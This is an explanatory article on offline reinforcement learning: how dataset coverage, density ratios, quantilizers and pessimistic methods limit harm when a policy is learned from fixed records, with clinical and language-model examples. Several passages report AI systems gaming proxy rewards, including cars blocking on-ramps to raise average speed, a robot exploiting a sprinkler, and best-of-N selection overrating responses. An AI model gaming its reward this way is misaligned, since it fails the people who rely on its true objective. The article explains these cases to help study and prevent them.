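# Data coverage and the safety of conservative optimization from fixed datasets

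## What does it mean for a dataset to cover a policy?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of past decisions, without trying any actions itself. In ordinary ("online") reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. Offline records show outcomes only for the choices people made, so they hold no direct evidence about choices nobody made. Coverage is how much evidence a dataset holds about a particular way of acting, called a policy, and most guarantees about learning from fixed data depend on some measure of it.

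Many of the examples come from medicine, where researchers may not experiment on patients just to train an algorithm. They train on hospital records instead, and mostly test on them too. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 such healthcare studies. Forty-five evaluated their policies on historical data alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in humans.

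### A clinic and a chatbot

Suppose a clinic has kept its treatment records for ten years. At each visit, a doctor sees the patient's condition (the state, s) and chooses a treatment (the action, a). An analyst later gives the patient's outcome a numerical score (the reward, r). A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, in this case the doctors' habits. With many doctors, it is a mixture of policies, and the analyst may not know what it was.

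The reward is whatever the analyst chose to count. The analyst may estimate it wrongly for some treatment, which is the kind of error coverage theory developed around. A different error is to leave something out of the reward. An analyst who scores days out of hospital and forgets about pain can end up with a policy that achieves its predicted score but hurts people.

Treatment goes on over many visits, so what matters about a policy is its expected return, the average total reward it collects:

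J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy with a high J using only the records.

A language model answering a prompt is the same problem with a single visit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response, which may be several hundred tokens (word fragments) long, as one action. The episode ends after a single reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification, since nothing changes while the model writes except the text it has already written. Each record is a pair of responses with a human's choice between them, and a reward model fitted to those choices estimates the quality of any new response. The recorded responses usually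 come from the reference model, the one from which fine-tuning starts, although some datasets draw them from elsewhere.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

The obvious way to use the records is to estimate each treatment's reward and pick the treatment with the highest estimate. This works if every treatment has plenty of records, but it can fail badly if even one has few.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example. Two actions have true average rewards of 1 and 0, and each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains N − 1 tries of the good action and one try of the bad one. The good action's observed average is below 1 half the time, and the single observation of the bad action is above 1 at least 15% of the time. These events are independent, so choosing the action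 with the higher observed average selects the bad one with probability at least 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which lowers the expected reward by 1 whenever it happens. This bound doesn't shrink as N grows, because the estimate for the bad action still depends on one observation.

Picking the treatment with the highest average becomes riskier as the number of rarely tried alternatives grows. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that fits the clinic. The standard treatment always earns 1/2, and every alternative earns 1 for a quarter of patients and 0 for the rest. If the doctors tried one alternative once, it looks better than the standard with probability 1/4. If they tried twenty alternatives once each, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%. An analyst who picks the highest average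 will then almost certainly choose a treatment half as good as the standard one. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a more general result. For any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action fills over 90% of the log and picking the highest average still earns close to 0.3 less than the best action in expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, and the largest overestimates occur where data is thin. These errors spread across visits because the estimated value of a treatment today includes the estimated value of whatever looks best at the next visit. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that unseen choices are overestimated even when the training records come from an optimal policy. The same paper describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for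 patients with severe sepsis. Thin data could produce such advice, but so could the fact that the sickest patients get the most aggressive care and die most often, which makes aggressive care look bad in the records. Caution about rare actions does not correct this second problem. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that its own conservative method reduces overestimation of poorly supported actions but does not remove bias in who received which treatment.

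Best-of-N sampling is a simple example of the effect in language models. A model generates N responses to a prompt, and the one that a reward model scores highest is selected. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high. When N is large, the selected response is increasingly one that the reward model has overrated. This is called overoptimization, where true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising.

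### Measuring the mismatch

To say how thin the data is for a given policy, one first needs to know where that policy goes. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each pair of state and action over a whole run:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s,a at visit 0) + γ P(s,a at visit 1) + γ² P(s,a at visit 2) + …]

The factor in front makes the numbers add up to 1. Let d^D(s,a) be the share of the dataset made up of the pair (s,a). The density ratio d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a) is how many times as often the pair occurs under the new policy as in the dataset.

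Coverage depends on the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. Suppose the doctors stopped a drug early in 10% of cases, and half of those patients, but no others, had relapsed by the second visit. Relapses would then make up 5% of second visits in the records. Under a policy that always stops early, 50% of second visits would involve a relapse, ten times the share in the records, even if the policy then treated relapse exactly as the doctors had.

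The coverage coefficient of a policy is its largest density ratio:

C_π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a)

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinite. The coefficient is always at least 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1 and so one cannot be smaller than the other everywhere. It equals 1 when the policy visits everything exactly as often as it appears in the data.

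A simpler version of the clinic example has one visit, one kind of patient, and four treatments. The mixed policy gives treatment A to 90% of patients and treatment C to 10%.

| Treatment | Share of records | Ratio if a policy always uses it | Share under the mixed policy | Ratio under the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.7 | 90% | 1.5 |
| B | 39% | 2.6 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
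| D | 0% | infinite | 0% | 0 |

"Always C" has a coefficient of 100, so a log of 10,000 patients contains about 100 useful records for it. In general, a policy that always takes one action has about N divided by its coefficient useful records in a log of N. "Always D" has no useful records, so its coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that consistent improvement is impossible in this case without further assumptions. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, avoided the problem by restricting its recommendations to intensity levels that doctors had used.

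The maximum has a clear use. Let e(s,a) be the error of some estimate. Averaging e² under the new policy is the same as averaging it over the data with each term multiplied by the density ratio, so

average of e² under π ≤ C_π × average of e² on the data.

The bound can be exact. If an estimate is perfect for A and B but one point too high for C, its mean squared error is 0.01 on the records and 1 under "always C", a hundred times larger. Testing the estimate on held-out records from the same clinic would not reveal this problem.

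The maximum ratio of 10 seems harsh for the mixed policy, which gives treatment C to only a tenth of patients. Much of the work on language models instead uses the density ratio averaged over the new policy's choices, E_π[π/π_ref], where π_ref is the reference model. For the mixed policy in the table, this average is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.35. The maximum and the average can differ by much more. If tuning raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the rest almost unchanged, the maximum is 1,000 and the average is about 2. Both are infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action the data never contains.

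The average coefficient is enough to bound the reward model's mean error under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that error is at most the square root of (average coefficient × mean squared error on the data). With a mean squared error of 0.01 and an average coefficient of 25, the reward model could overrate the new policy by up to 0.5. In their best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing responses can avoid this dependence on coverage, however much computation it uses. For any method, and any coefficient C of 16 or more that some policy reaches, there are cases in which the method falls short of a policy with coefficient at most C by at least a quarter of the square root of (C × mean squared error). They also show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs as well as any method can when the maximum coefficient is small, but loses that guarantee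 when only the average is small.

The theory compares shares of visits rather than whole patient histories because the ratio between two policies' chances of producing the same history can grow exponentially with its length. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with one state, two actions, and a log produced by coin flips. A policy that always takes the first action has an occupancy ratio of 2, however long the run. But it is 2²⁰ times as likely as the coin flips to produce a history of 20 first actions, a ratio of over a million. Occupancy ratios avoid this growth because different histories lead back to the same state.

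A language model never returns to the same state while generating text, because each token it writes becomes part of the state. The probability ratios of the individual tokens therefore multiply. If tuning makes each token of a 200-token response just 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. So even small per-token changes can easily produce large maximum ratios.

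### Every policy, or one good one

Each policy has its own coefficient, so a guarantee must specify which coefficients need to be small. For an optimizer that maximizes estimated reward, the standard guarantees require all of them to be small. The optimizer could choose any policy whose reward is overestimated by chance, so the bound depends on the largest C_π among all the policies it could output. This requirement is called all-policy coverage, or global coverage by Song and colleagues. The clinic data don't meet it because "always D" is a policy. Without D, the all-policy coefficient is 100, set by the rarest remaining treatment.

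Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy. If A is the best treatment, the clinic's records meet this requirement because "always A" has a coefficient of 1.7, regardless of how much evidence they contain on C and D. The covered policy serves as the comparator, the policy that the learned policy is compared with in a guarantee. It needn't be the best possible policy, because a guarantee relative to a decent, well-covered comparator is still useful. Pessimistic methods, which judge each option by the lowest value consistent with the data, need only single-policy coverage.

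In the two-action example from Chen and colleagues, the good action fills all but one of the N records, so its coefficient is N/(N − 1), which is nearly perfect. The bad action fills the remaining record, so its coefficient is N. Collecting more records of the good action therefore improves single-policy coverage slightly but makes all-policy coverage steadily worse.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the coefficient of the best policy to place datasets on a scale. When the coefficient is 1, the data comes from an expert and plain imitation is enough. At higher values, the data mixes good and bad decisions, and a learner has to tell them apart.

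All-policy coverage is a demanding requirement. With K actions in a single state, the lowest possible coefficient is K, which occurs when the log contains every action equally often. A coefficient of 4 is tolerable when there are four treatments to choose from. In the board game Go, as *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) points out, almost every position and move is reachable under some policy, so data that covers them all evenly has a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. A language model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. If the optimizer may choose any of them, the coefficient is at least that large. Most of those responses are gibberish that no sensible training run would produce, but the definition still counts them unless someone restricts the set of policies.

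### What shared features change

Raw density ratios measure coverage separately for each action, so records of a 10 mg dose don't count toward coverage of an 11 mg dose. Real estimators generalize across actions, which can greatly weaken the coverage requirement.

Suppose the clinic gave half its patients no drug and half 10 mg, and suppose the benefit is linear in the dose. A baseline and a slope then determine the benefit at every dose, and the records are enough to estimate both. A policy of giving everyone 5 mg has an infinite density ratio because no patient got 5 mg, but its effect is still easy to estimate because it lies halfway between the well-measured effects of 0 and 10 mg.

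Jiang and Xie give the coefficient that captures this. Describe each state and action by a list of features φ, here the constant 1 and the dose. Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data, a matrix recording how much the data varies in each direction. For estimating a policy's return, the coefficient is at most

E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ],

where E_π[φ] is the policy's average feature list. For the clinic this works out to 1 + ((mean dose − 5)/5)². It is 1 at 5 mg, 2 at 10 mg, 10 at 20 mg and 26 at 30 mg. Coverage now fades with distance from the data and no longer drops to nothing at the first untried dose. Only the average matters, too: giving half the patients nothing and half 20 mg has the same mean dose as giving everyone 10 mg, and so the same coefficient of 2, because errors at the two ends partly cancel.

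The data need only span the feature directions the policy uses. Che describes a stricter condition, feature coverage, which requires the data to vary by some minimum amount in every direction, regardless of the policy. Data from a clinic that gave every patient 10 mg would fail this condition. Even ten thousand such records would determine one point on the dose-response line but could not determine its slope.

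All of this assumes that the straight line is correct. This is an instance of what theorists call realizability, which means that the functions being fitted include the right one. If the drug turns toxic at 15 mg, the coefficient for 20 mg is still 10, and with enough records the estimate for 20 mg will be precise but wrong. The records contain no dose above 10 mg that could reveal the error.

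## Why does staying near the data limit harm, even harm nobody measured?

An analyst can use a straight line through two doses to estimate the effect of a dose that no patient received, provided the line is right. Raw density ratios don't allow such extrapolation, but they support a guarantee that needs no model of how harm occurs. If no state-action pair occurs more than C times as often under a new policy as in the data, the policy's average harm is at most C times the average harm in the data.

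The proof is short. Let c(s,a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the chance that treatment a gives a patient in state s an allergic reaction. Write w(s,a) for the density ratio d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a). Then

E_π[c] = Σ d^π c = Σ d^D w c ≤ C × Σ d^D c = C × E_D[c],

where the sums run over all pairs of state and action, E_π averages over the new policy's visits, and E_D averages over the data. The second step is a change of measure: it rewrites an average under one distribution as a weighted average under another. This is the earlier bound on squared estimation error, with a cost in place of the error.

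This argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the cost could be pain that the analyst forgot to score, or a side effect that nobody will discover for ten years. The cost must be non-negative, because harms and benefits that cancel out in the data may not cancel under a policy that keeps some of the doctors' choices and drops others.

In the clinic with four treatments, the mixed policy gave A to 90% of patients and C to 10%, so its ratios were 1.5 and 10. Suppose 1 patient in 10,000 in the log had a serious reaction, and one treatment caused all of these reactions. The mixed policy would produce them 1.5 times as often as the doctors did if that treatment is A, never if it is B, and ten times as often if it is C, which is the most the bound allows. An analyst who doesn't know which treatment causes the reactions has to plan for the factor of ten.

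A policy with C = 50 could harm up to 1 patient in 200. That figure assumes the log's harm rate is the true rate, but one reaction in 10,000 patients could easily be luck. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), which presents a method for retraining a controller without losing its safety record, gives the correction for a log with no harmful cases. If none of N independent runs ended in harm, with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most the ε that solves (1 − ε)^N = β. For 10,000 cases without harm and 95% confidence, ε is about 3 in 10,000, so the bound at C = 50 is 1.5%. A single harmful case raises the upper limit on the true rate to about 4.7 in 10,000 and the bound to 2.4%.

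A log with no recorded harm is evidence only about the harms somebody looked for. The inequality still holds for a harm nobody measured, but nobody can calculate the value of the bound. We know only that the new policy does at most C times as much of that harm as the doctors were doing without knowing it.

The comparison also assumes that a treatment carries the same risk under both policies when given in the same recorded state. This can fail when doctors act on information they don't record. Say 1% of patients mention an allergy, and doctors withhold the drug from them without recording why. The doctors give the drug to half of the other patients. A policy of giving it to everyone has a recorded density ratio of about 2, and the log contains no allergic reactions, so the bound is zero. The policy would harm the 1% of patients with the allergy. Their true density ratio is infinite, but the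 records don't show who they are.

### Using the average ratio

The average ratio limits harm as well, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that bounded the reward model's error:

E_π[c] = E_D[w c] ≤ √(E_D[w²] × E_D[c²])

The first factor, E_D[w²], equals the average coefficient, E_π[w], because weighting by one w turns an average over the data into an average over the policy. The cost c is between 0 and 1, so c² is never larger than c. The new policy's harm rate is therefore at most the square root of (average coefficient × harm rate in the data).

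Tuning the language model described earlier raised one response from one in a million to one in a thousand, with a maximum ratio of 1,000 and an average of about 2. If 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses does harm, the maximum limits the tuned model's rate to 10% and the average limits it to 1.4%. At the same harm rate, the clinic's mixed policy has a lower limit from its maximum of 10, which gives 0.1%, than from its average of 2.35, which gives 1.5%. Both limits are valid, so an analyst can use the smaller one. The average's limit is less useful for rare harms because it contains a square root, so a harm that is a hundred times rarer in the data lowers the limit only tenfold.

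Subtracting the data's averages before applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives a related form:

|E_π[c] − E_D[c]| ≤ √(χ² × variance of c in the data)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average coefficient minus 1. This form works for quantities that can be negative, so it applies to rewards as well as costs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an optimizer with a built-in cap on its density ratios. This optimizer, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that ignores whether it causes a crash. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before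 and the rest are never chosen, so C = 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution when picking from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times when picking from the top 1%.

The clinic's mixed policy is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If the analyst's estimates rank C first and A second, the top tenth of the doctors' decisions contains all the C prescriptions, which are 1% of the log, and enough A prescriptions to fill the other 9%. Scaled up to 100%, that is 10% C and 90% A. Best-of-N sampling also caps the ratio, at N, because a response must be among the N draws to win, and that is at most N times as likely as getting it in one draw.

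No policy with the same cap on harm has a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. A policy that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the data's level for every conceivable kind of harm must also do so when only one action is harmful, so it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the data. The highest-scoring policy under that limit starts with the best actions and makes each one 1/q times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

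*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward and an unstated part, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k on average on the unstated part. If the unstated part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its stated reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the unstated part can be hugely positive or negative, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee, because the demonstrations might combine large hidden harms with equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could select only the harmful ones.

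Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately poor stated rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In one game, a hopping robot earned its stated reward by leaning forward, and the fully optimized agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat full optimization in all three games, but they substantially beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy that the theorem describes.

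Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about AI agents, ask where a trusted base distribution would come from. They also point out that choosing q requires knowing the base distribution's average harm, which nobody has measured. If that average is 0.01 and the designer will accept 0.1, then q should be 0.1, but a designer who doesn't know the average has to guess. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that failure may come suddenly.

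According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave badly when ordinary actions have very high or very low value. If decisions from the base distribution do 100 units of hidden harm and 101 units of good on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do up to 1,000 units of harm, with no guarantee that the good would also increase.

### When a proxy stops tracking the true reward

A cap on harm doesn't show that the new policy is better than the old one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, get a guarantee of improvement by assuming that the stated reward correlates with the true reward, with correlation r above zero, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They call such a reward a proxy, and they define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

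In one traffic simulation, the true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy optimized for speed had self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

To derive the bound, measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and call the true one Z and the proxy Z̃. Under the base policy, the difference Z̃ − rZ has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². The chi-squared inequality limits how far that average can move under a new policy, and rearranging gives

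true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancies. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19 standard deviations. If it takes a χ² of 4 to reach the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25, and the true reward may have got worse.

The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so a policy that maximizes this expression never does worse than the base policy. But it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a problem where some policy improves both rewards, but the bound is at most zero for every policy. A designer also has to guess r, because it is a correlation with a reward they can't observe.

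*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a formula for the worst true reward consistent with a given r. For the two cases above, the formula gives 0.20 and −0.24, so the original bound was already close to exact there. The formula also changes how strongly training penalizes departures, and in the paper's experiments the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original penalty.

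Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings. The agents trained by trial and error and weren't limited to a fixed dataset, so the failures came from a wrong reward and not from thin data. Besides traffic, the settings were:

- a pandemic simulator where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs;
- a diabetes simulator where the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health;
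- a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the truth;
- a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
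|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the base policy. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty outperformed it in every environment. They achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulator, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. These figures are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. For the chatbot, penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing actions, so its results compare only KL with chi-squared, and the difference is small.

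### Small changes over many steps

The KL penalty on actions failed in the diabetes simulator because it compares the learned policy with the base policy one decision at a time. The learned policy gave only slightly less insulin at any one moment, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for essentially any penalty on differences in action probabilities, there is a problem where some policy raises the penalized score and lowers the true reward.

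Suppose, for example, that the doctors permanently discharge 1% of their remaining patients at each visit and a new policy discharges 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies at each visit is only about 0.004, but after 50 visits the new policy has discharged 64% of patients and the doctors only 39%. If discharged patients do badly, that difference matters a great deal, and a penalty on occupancy would reflect it.

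Probability ratios for whole histories grow much faster, because the ratios at each step multiply, as token ratios do. A 5% increase per step becomes a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. Quantilizers have the same problem, since two independent decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely.

Cloete and colleagues use this multiplication in a safety guarantee for whole runs. If the base policy breaks a safety rule with probability at most ε, and no action at any step becomes more than α times as likely, then the new policy breaks the rule with probability at most ε × α^T over T steps. With ε at 3 in 10,000 and α at 1.05, this bound is about 4% for 100 steps, but for 200 steps it exceeds 100% and is useless. To keep α^T to 50, α must be about 1.04 for 100 steps and 1.004 for 1,000. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the bound for tasks with short episodes.

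The same growth undermines importance sampling, the most direct way to evaluate a new policy from old records. This method multiplies each recorded history's total reward by how many times more likely the new policy is to produce that history than the behaviour policy, then averages the results. The estimate is correct on average as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new one might. But in the coin-flip log, only about one history in a million matches a policy that takes the first action 20 times in a row. With 10,000 histories, the estimate is zero 99% of the time, and a single match makes it about 100 times too large. The number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon.

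Every history passes through the same state, so the occupancy ratio is still only 2. The change-of-measure bound therefore limits harm to at most twice the level in the data, provided the harm depends only on the current state and action.

Some harms depend on the sequence of actions. For example, a drug might be safe in single courses but damage the kidneys after 20 in a row. If doctors at a clinic flipped a coin at each of 20 visits to decide whether to give it, about one patient in a million would get all 20 courses. A policy of always giving the drug would harm everyone, but its occupancy ratio would still be 2. The bound fails because the state leaves out the number of consecutive courses, which the harm depends on. Adding that number to the state makes the bound valid again, but the ratio for the twentieth course is then over a million.

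### Harm the data already contains

The bound is a multiple of the harm rate in the data, so a high harm rate can make it useless. If the doctors harmed 1 patient in 20, a policy that copies them exactly also harms 1 in 20. For a policy with C = 50, the bound is 50 × 5% = 250%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit harm at all. For a language model, the starting point is usually the reference model, so the bound is a multiple of that model's harm rate.

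The bound also gives no guarantee for actions that never appear in the data, because the ratio there is infinite. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't constrain those actions either, so their true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

Catastrophes are a problem even when every ratio is small, because the harm from one event can outweigh its rarity. For example, a policy for approving batches of a drug could approve a contaminated batch that kills 10,000 people. If the log contains 10,000 approvals and no such disaster, the upper limit on the policy's disaster rate at C = 50 is still 1.5%, which allows for up to 150 expected deaths per approval. To lower that limit to one in a million, the rate in the data would have to be below 1 in 50 million, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 150 million approvals without a disaster. Even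 for a policy that copied the existing approvals exactly, it would take about 3 million.

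## What does pessimism guarantee when only some policies are covered?

Density ratios limit the harm a chosen policy can do, but the analyst still has to choose the policy. A pessimistic analyst picks the one whose lowest plausible value is highest.

Say the clinic scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Treatment A has 1,000 records with an average of 0.60. Treatment B has two records, both perfect, so its average is 1.0. (Theorists call a one-visit problem like this a bandit.) Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray from the true mean, gives each treatment a lower bound:

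average − √(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

Here n is the number of records, and the logarithm allows for two treatments and a 5% chance that either bound is wrong. The lower bound is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 for A and 1.0 − 0.96 = 0.04 for B. An analyst who maximizes the average picks B, and a pessimist picks A. The pessimist would pick B if it had ten perfect results, which would raise its lower bound to 0.57.

The guarantee for this rule has a very short proof. Let J(π) be a policy's true value and L(π) a lower bound on it, and suppose the lower bounds hold for every policy at once. Then for any comparator,

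J(comparator) − J(chosen)
≤ J(comparator) − L(chosen), because L(chosen) ≤ J(chosen),
≤ J(comparator) − L(comparator), because the chosen policy has the highest L.

The loss is at most the amount by which the pessimist underestimates the comparator's value. If B had ten perfect results and the pessimist switched from A to B, B could be at most about 0.09 worse than A (twice A's margin of error), unless one of the bounds failed. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) uses the same argument for a family of pessimistic rules.

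An analyst who picks the option with the highest average can lose more, because any overestimate of that option adds to the loss. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this extra loss spurious correlation, because the lucky results that make an option look good also lead the analyst to pick it. Pessimism removes this loss but leaves the uncertainty about the best policy itself, which Jin and colleagues prove no method can remove.

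### Working backwards through the visits

Lower bounds are harder to calculate when treatment goes on over many visits. The analyst could subtract a margin based on each policy's coverage coefficient, but as Jiang and Xie point out, that coefficient depends on how often the policy reaches each state, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Jin and colleagues attach a margin to each state and action instead. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last visit and works backwards. At each visit it does the following:

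1. For every record, add the reward to the pessimistic value of the state the patient reached next. After the last visit, that value is zero.
2. Fit a function to these totals, to estimate the value of each treatment in each state.
3. Calculate a margin b(s,a) wide enough that the true average total is very likely to lie within it.
4. Subtract the margin from the estimate.
5. In each state, choose the treatment with the highest result, and use that result as the state's pessimistic value at the visit before.

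Suppose 500 patients make two visits each, and only the score at the second visit counts. After treatment X, 90% of patients are stable at the second visit and 10% have relapsed. After treatment Y, 40% are stable and 60% have relapsed. The table uses a margin of 1/√n to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Situation | Treatment | Records | Estimate | Margin | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
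| Second visit, stable | Usual care | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Second visit, relapsed | Usual care | 99 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second visit, relapsed | New drug | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First visit | X | 400 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| First visit | Y | 100 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The pessimist gives X and then usual care. Without the margins, the one relapsed patient who did well on the new drug would make relapse look like the better state, worth 1.00 against 0.70. Y would then score 0.88 and X 0.73, so the analyst would choose Y, which makes most patients relapse.

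The margins make the result a lower bound at every visit. If the values passed back from the next visit are no higher than the true ones, then the fitted values minus their margins are no higher than the true ones either, and this carries on back to the first visit. The shortfall against any comparator is then at most

2 × the sum over visits of E_comparator[b(s,a)],

where the average is over the states and actions that the comparator visits. For a comparator that gives X and then usual care, this is 2 × (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.21. For one that gives X and then the new drug after a relapse, it is 0.39. The margin for Y appears in neither sum.

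Online algorithms often add a margin like this to their estimates so that they try uncertain actions and learn from the results. Jin and colleagues subtract it instead, because an offline learner never sees those results.

For estimates that are linear in a list of features φ, the margin is

b(s,a) = (β/√n) × √(φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ),

where n is now the size of the dataset, Σ_D is again the average of φφᵀ over the data, and β grows with the number of features and visits. (In practice the analyst adds a small constant to the matrix so that it has an inverse.) If each state and action has its own feature, the margin is β divided by the square root of the number of records for that pair. In the clinic that gave half its patients nothing and half 10 mg, the margin is β/√n at 5 mg, 1.4 times that at 10 mg, 3.2 times at 20 mg and 5.1 times at 30 mg.

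These growing margins won't necessarily keep the dose near the data. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.02 per mg and β/√n is 0.05. The margin never grows by more than 0.01 per mg, so the lower bound keeps rising with the dose: 0.13 at 10 mg, 0.24 at 20 mg and 0.35 at 30 mg. The pessimist would therefore recommend the largest dose available. The margin covers uncertainty about the line's position and slope, but not the chance that the true relationship isn't linear.

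Jin and colleagues assume very little about the data. Doctors may choose treatments in any way, even adversarially, but given the recorded state and treatment, the outcome must follow the same probabilities that the new policy will face. The clinic where doctors withheld a drug from patients with unrecorded allergies breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Jin and colleagues assume more about the problem, since their main result requires both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state to be linear in known features. For such problems, they prove that no method can beat theirs by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and the number of visits.

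A margin based only on the number of records is often too wide. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, base it mainly on how much the outcomes vary. The main term of their bound on the shortfall against an optimal policy π* is

Σ d^π*(s,a) × √(variance of what follows (s,a) / (n × d^D(s,a))),

summed over visits, states and actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms. It requires only that the data contain some records of everything one optimal policy does. Yin and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower limit for individual problems, so no method could do much better even on a particular easy case. If treatments have completely predictable results, the variance is zero and the shortfall falls roughly as 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n.

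### Pessimism without a margin for every action

Pointwise margins are easy to calculate for linear functions but hard for most others. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) get a lower bound on the value of a whole policy without calculating these margins.

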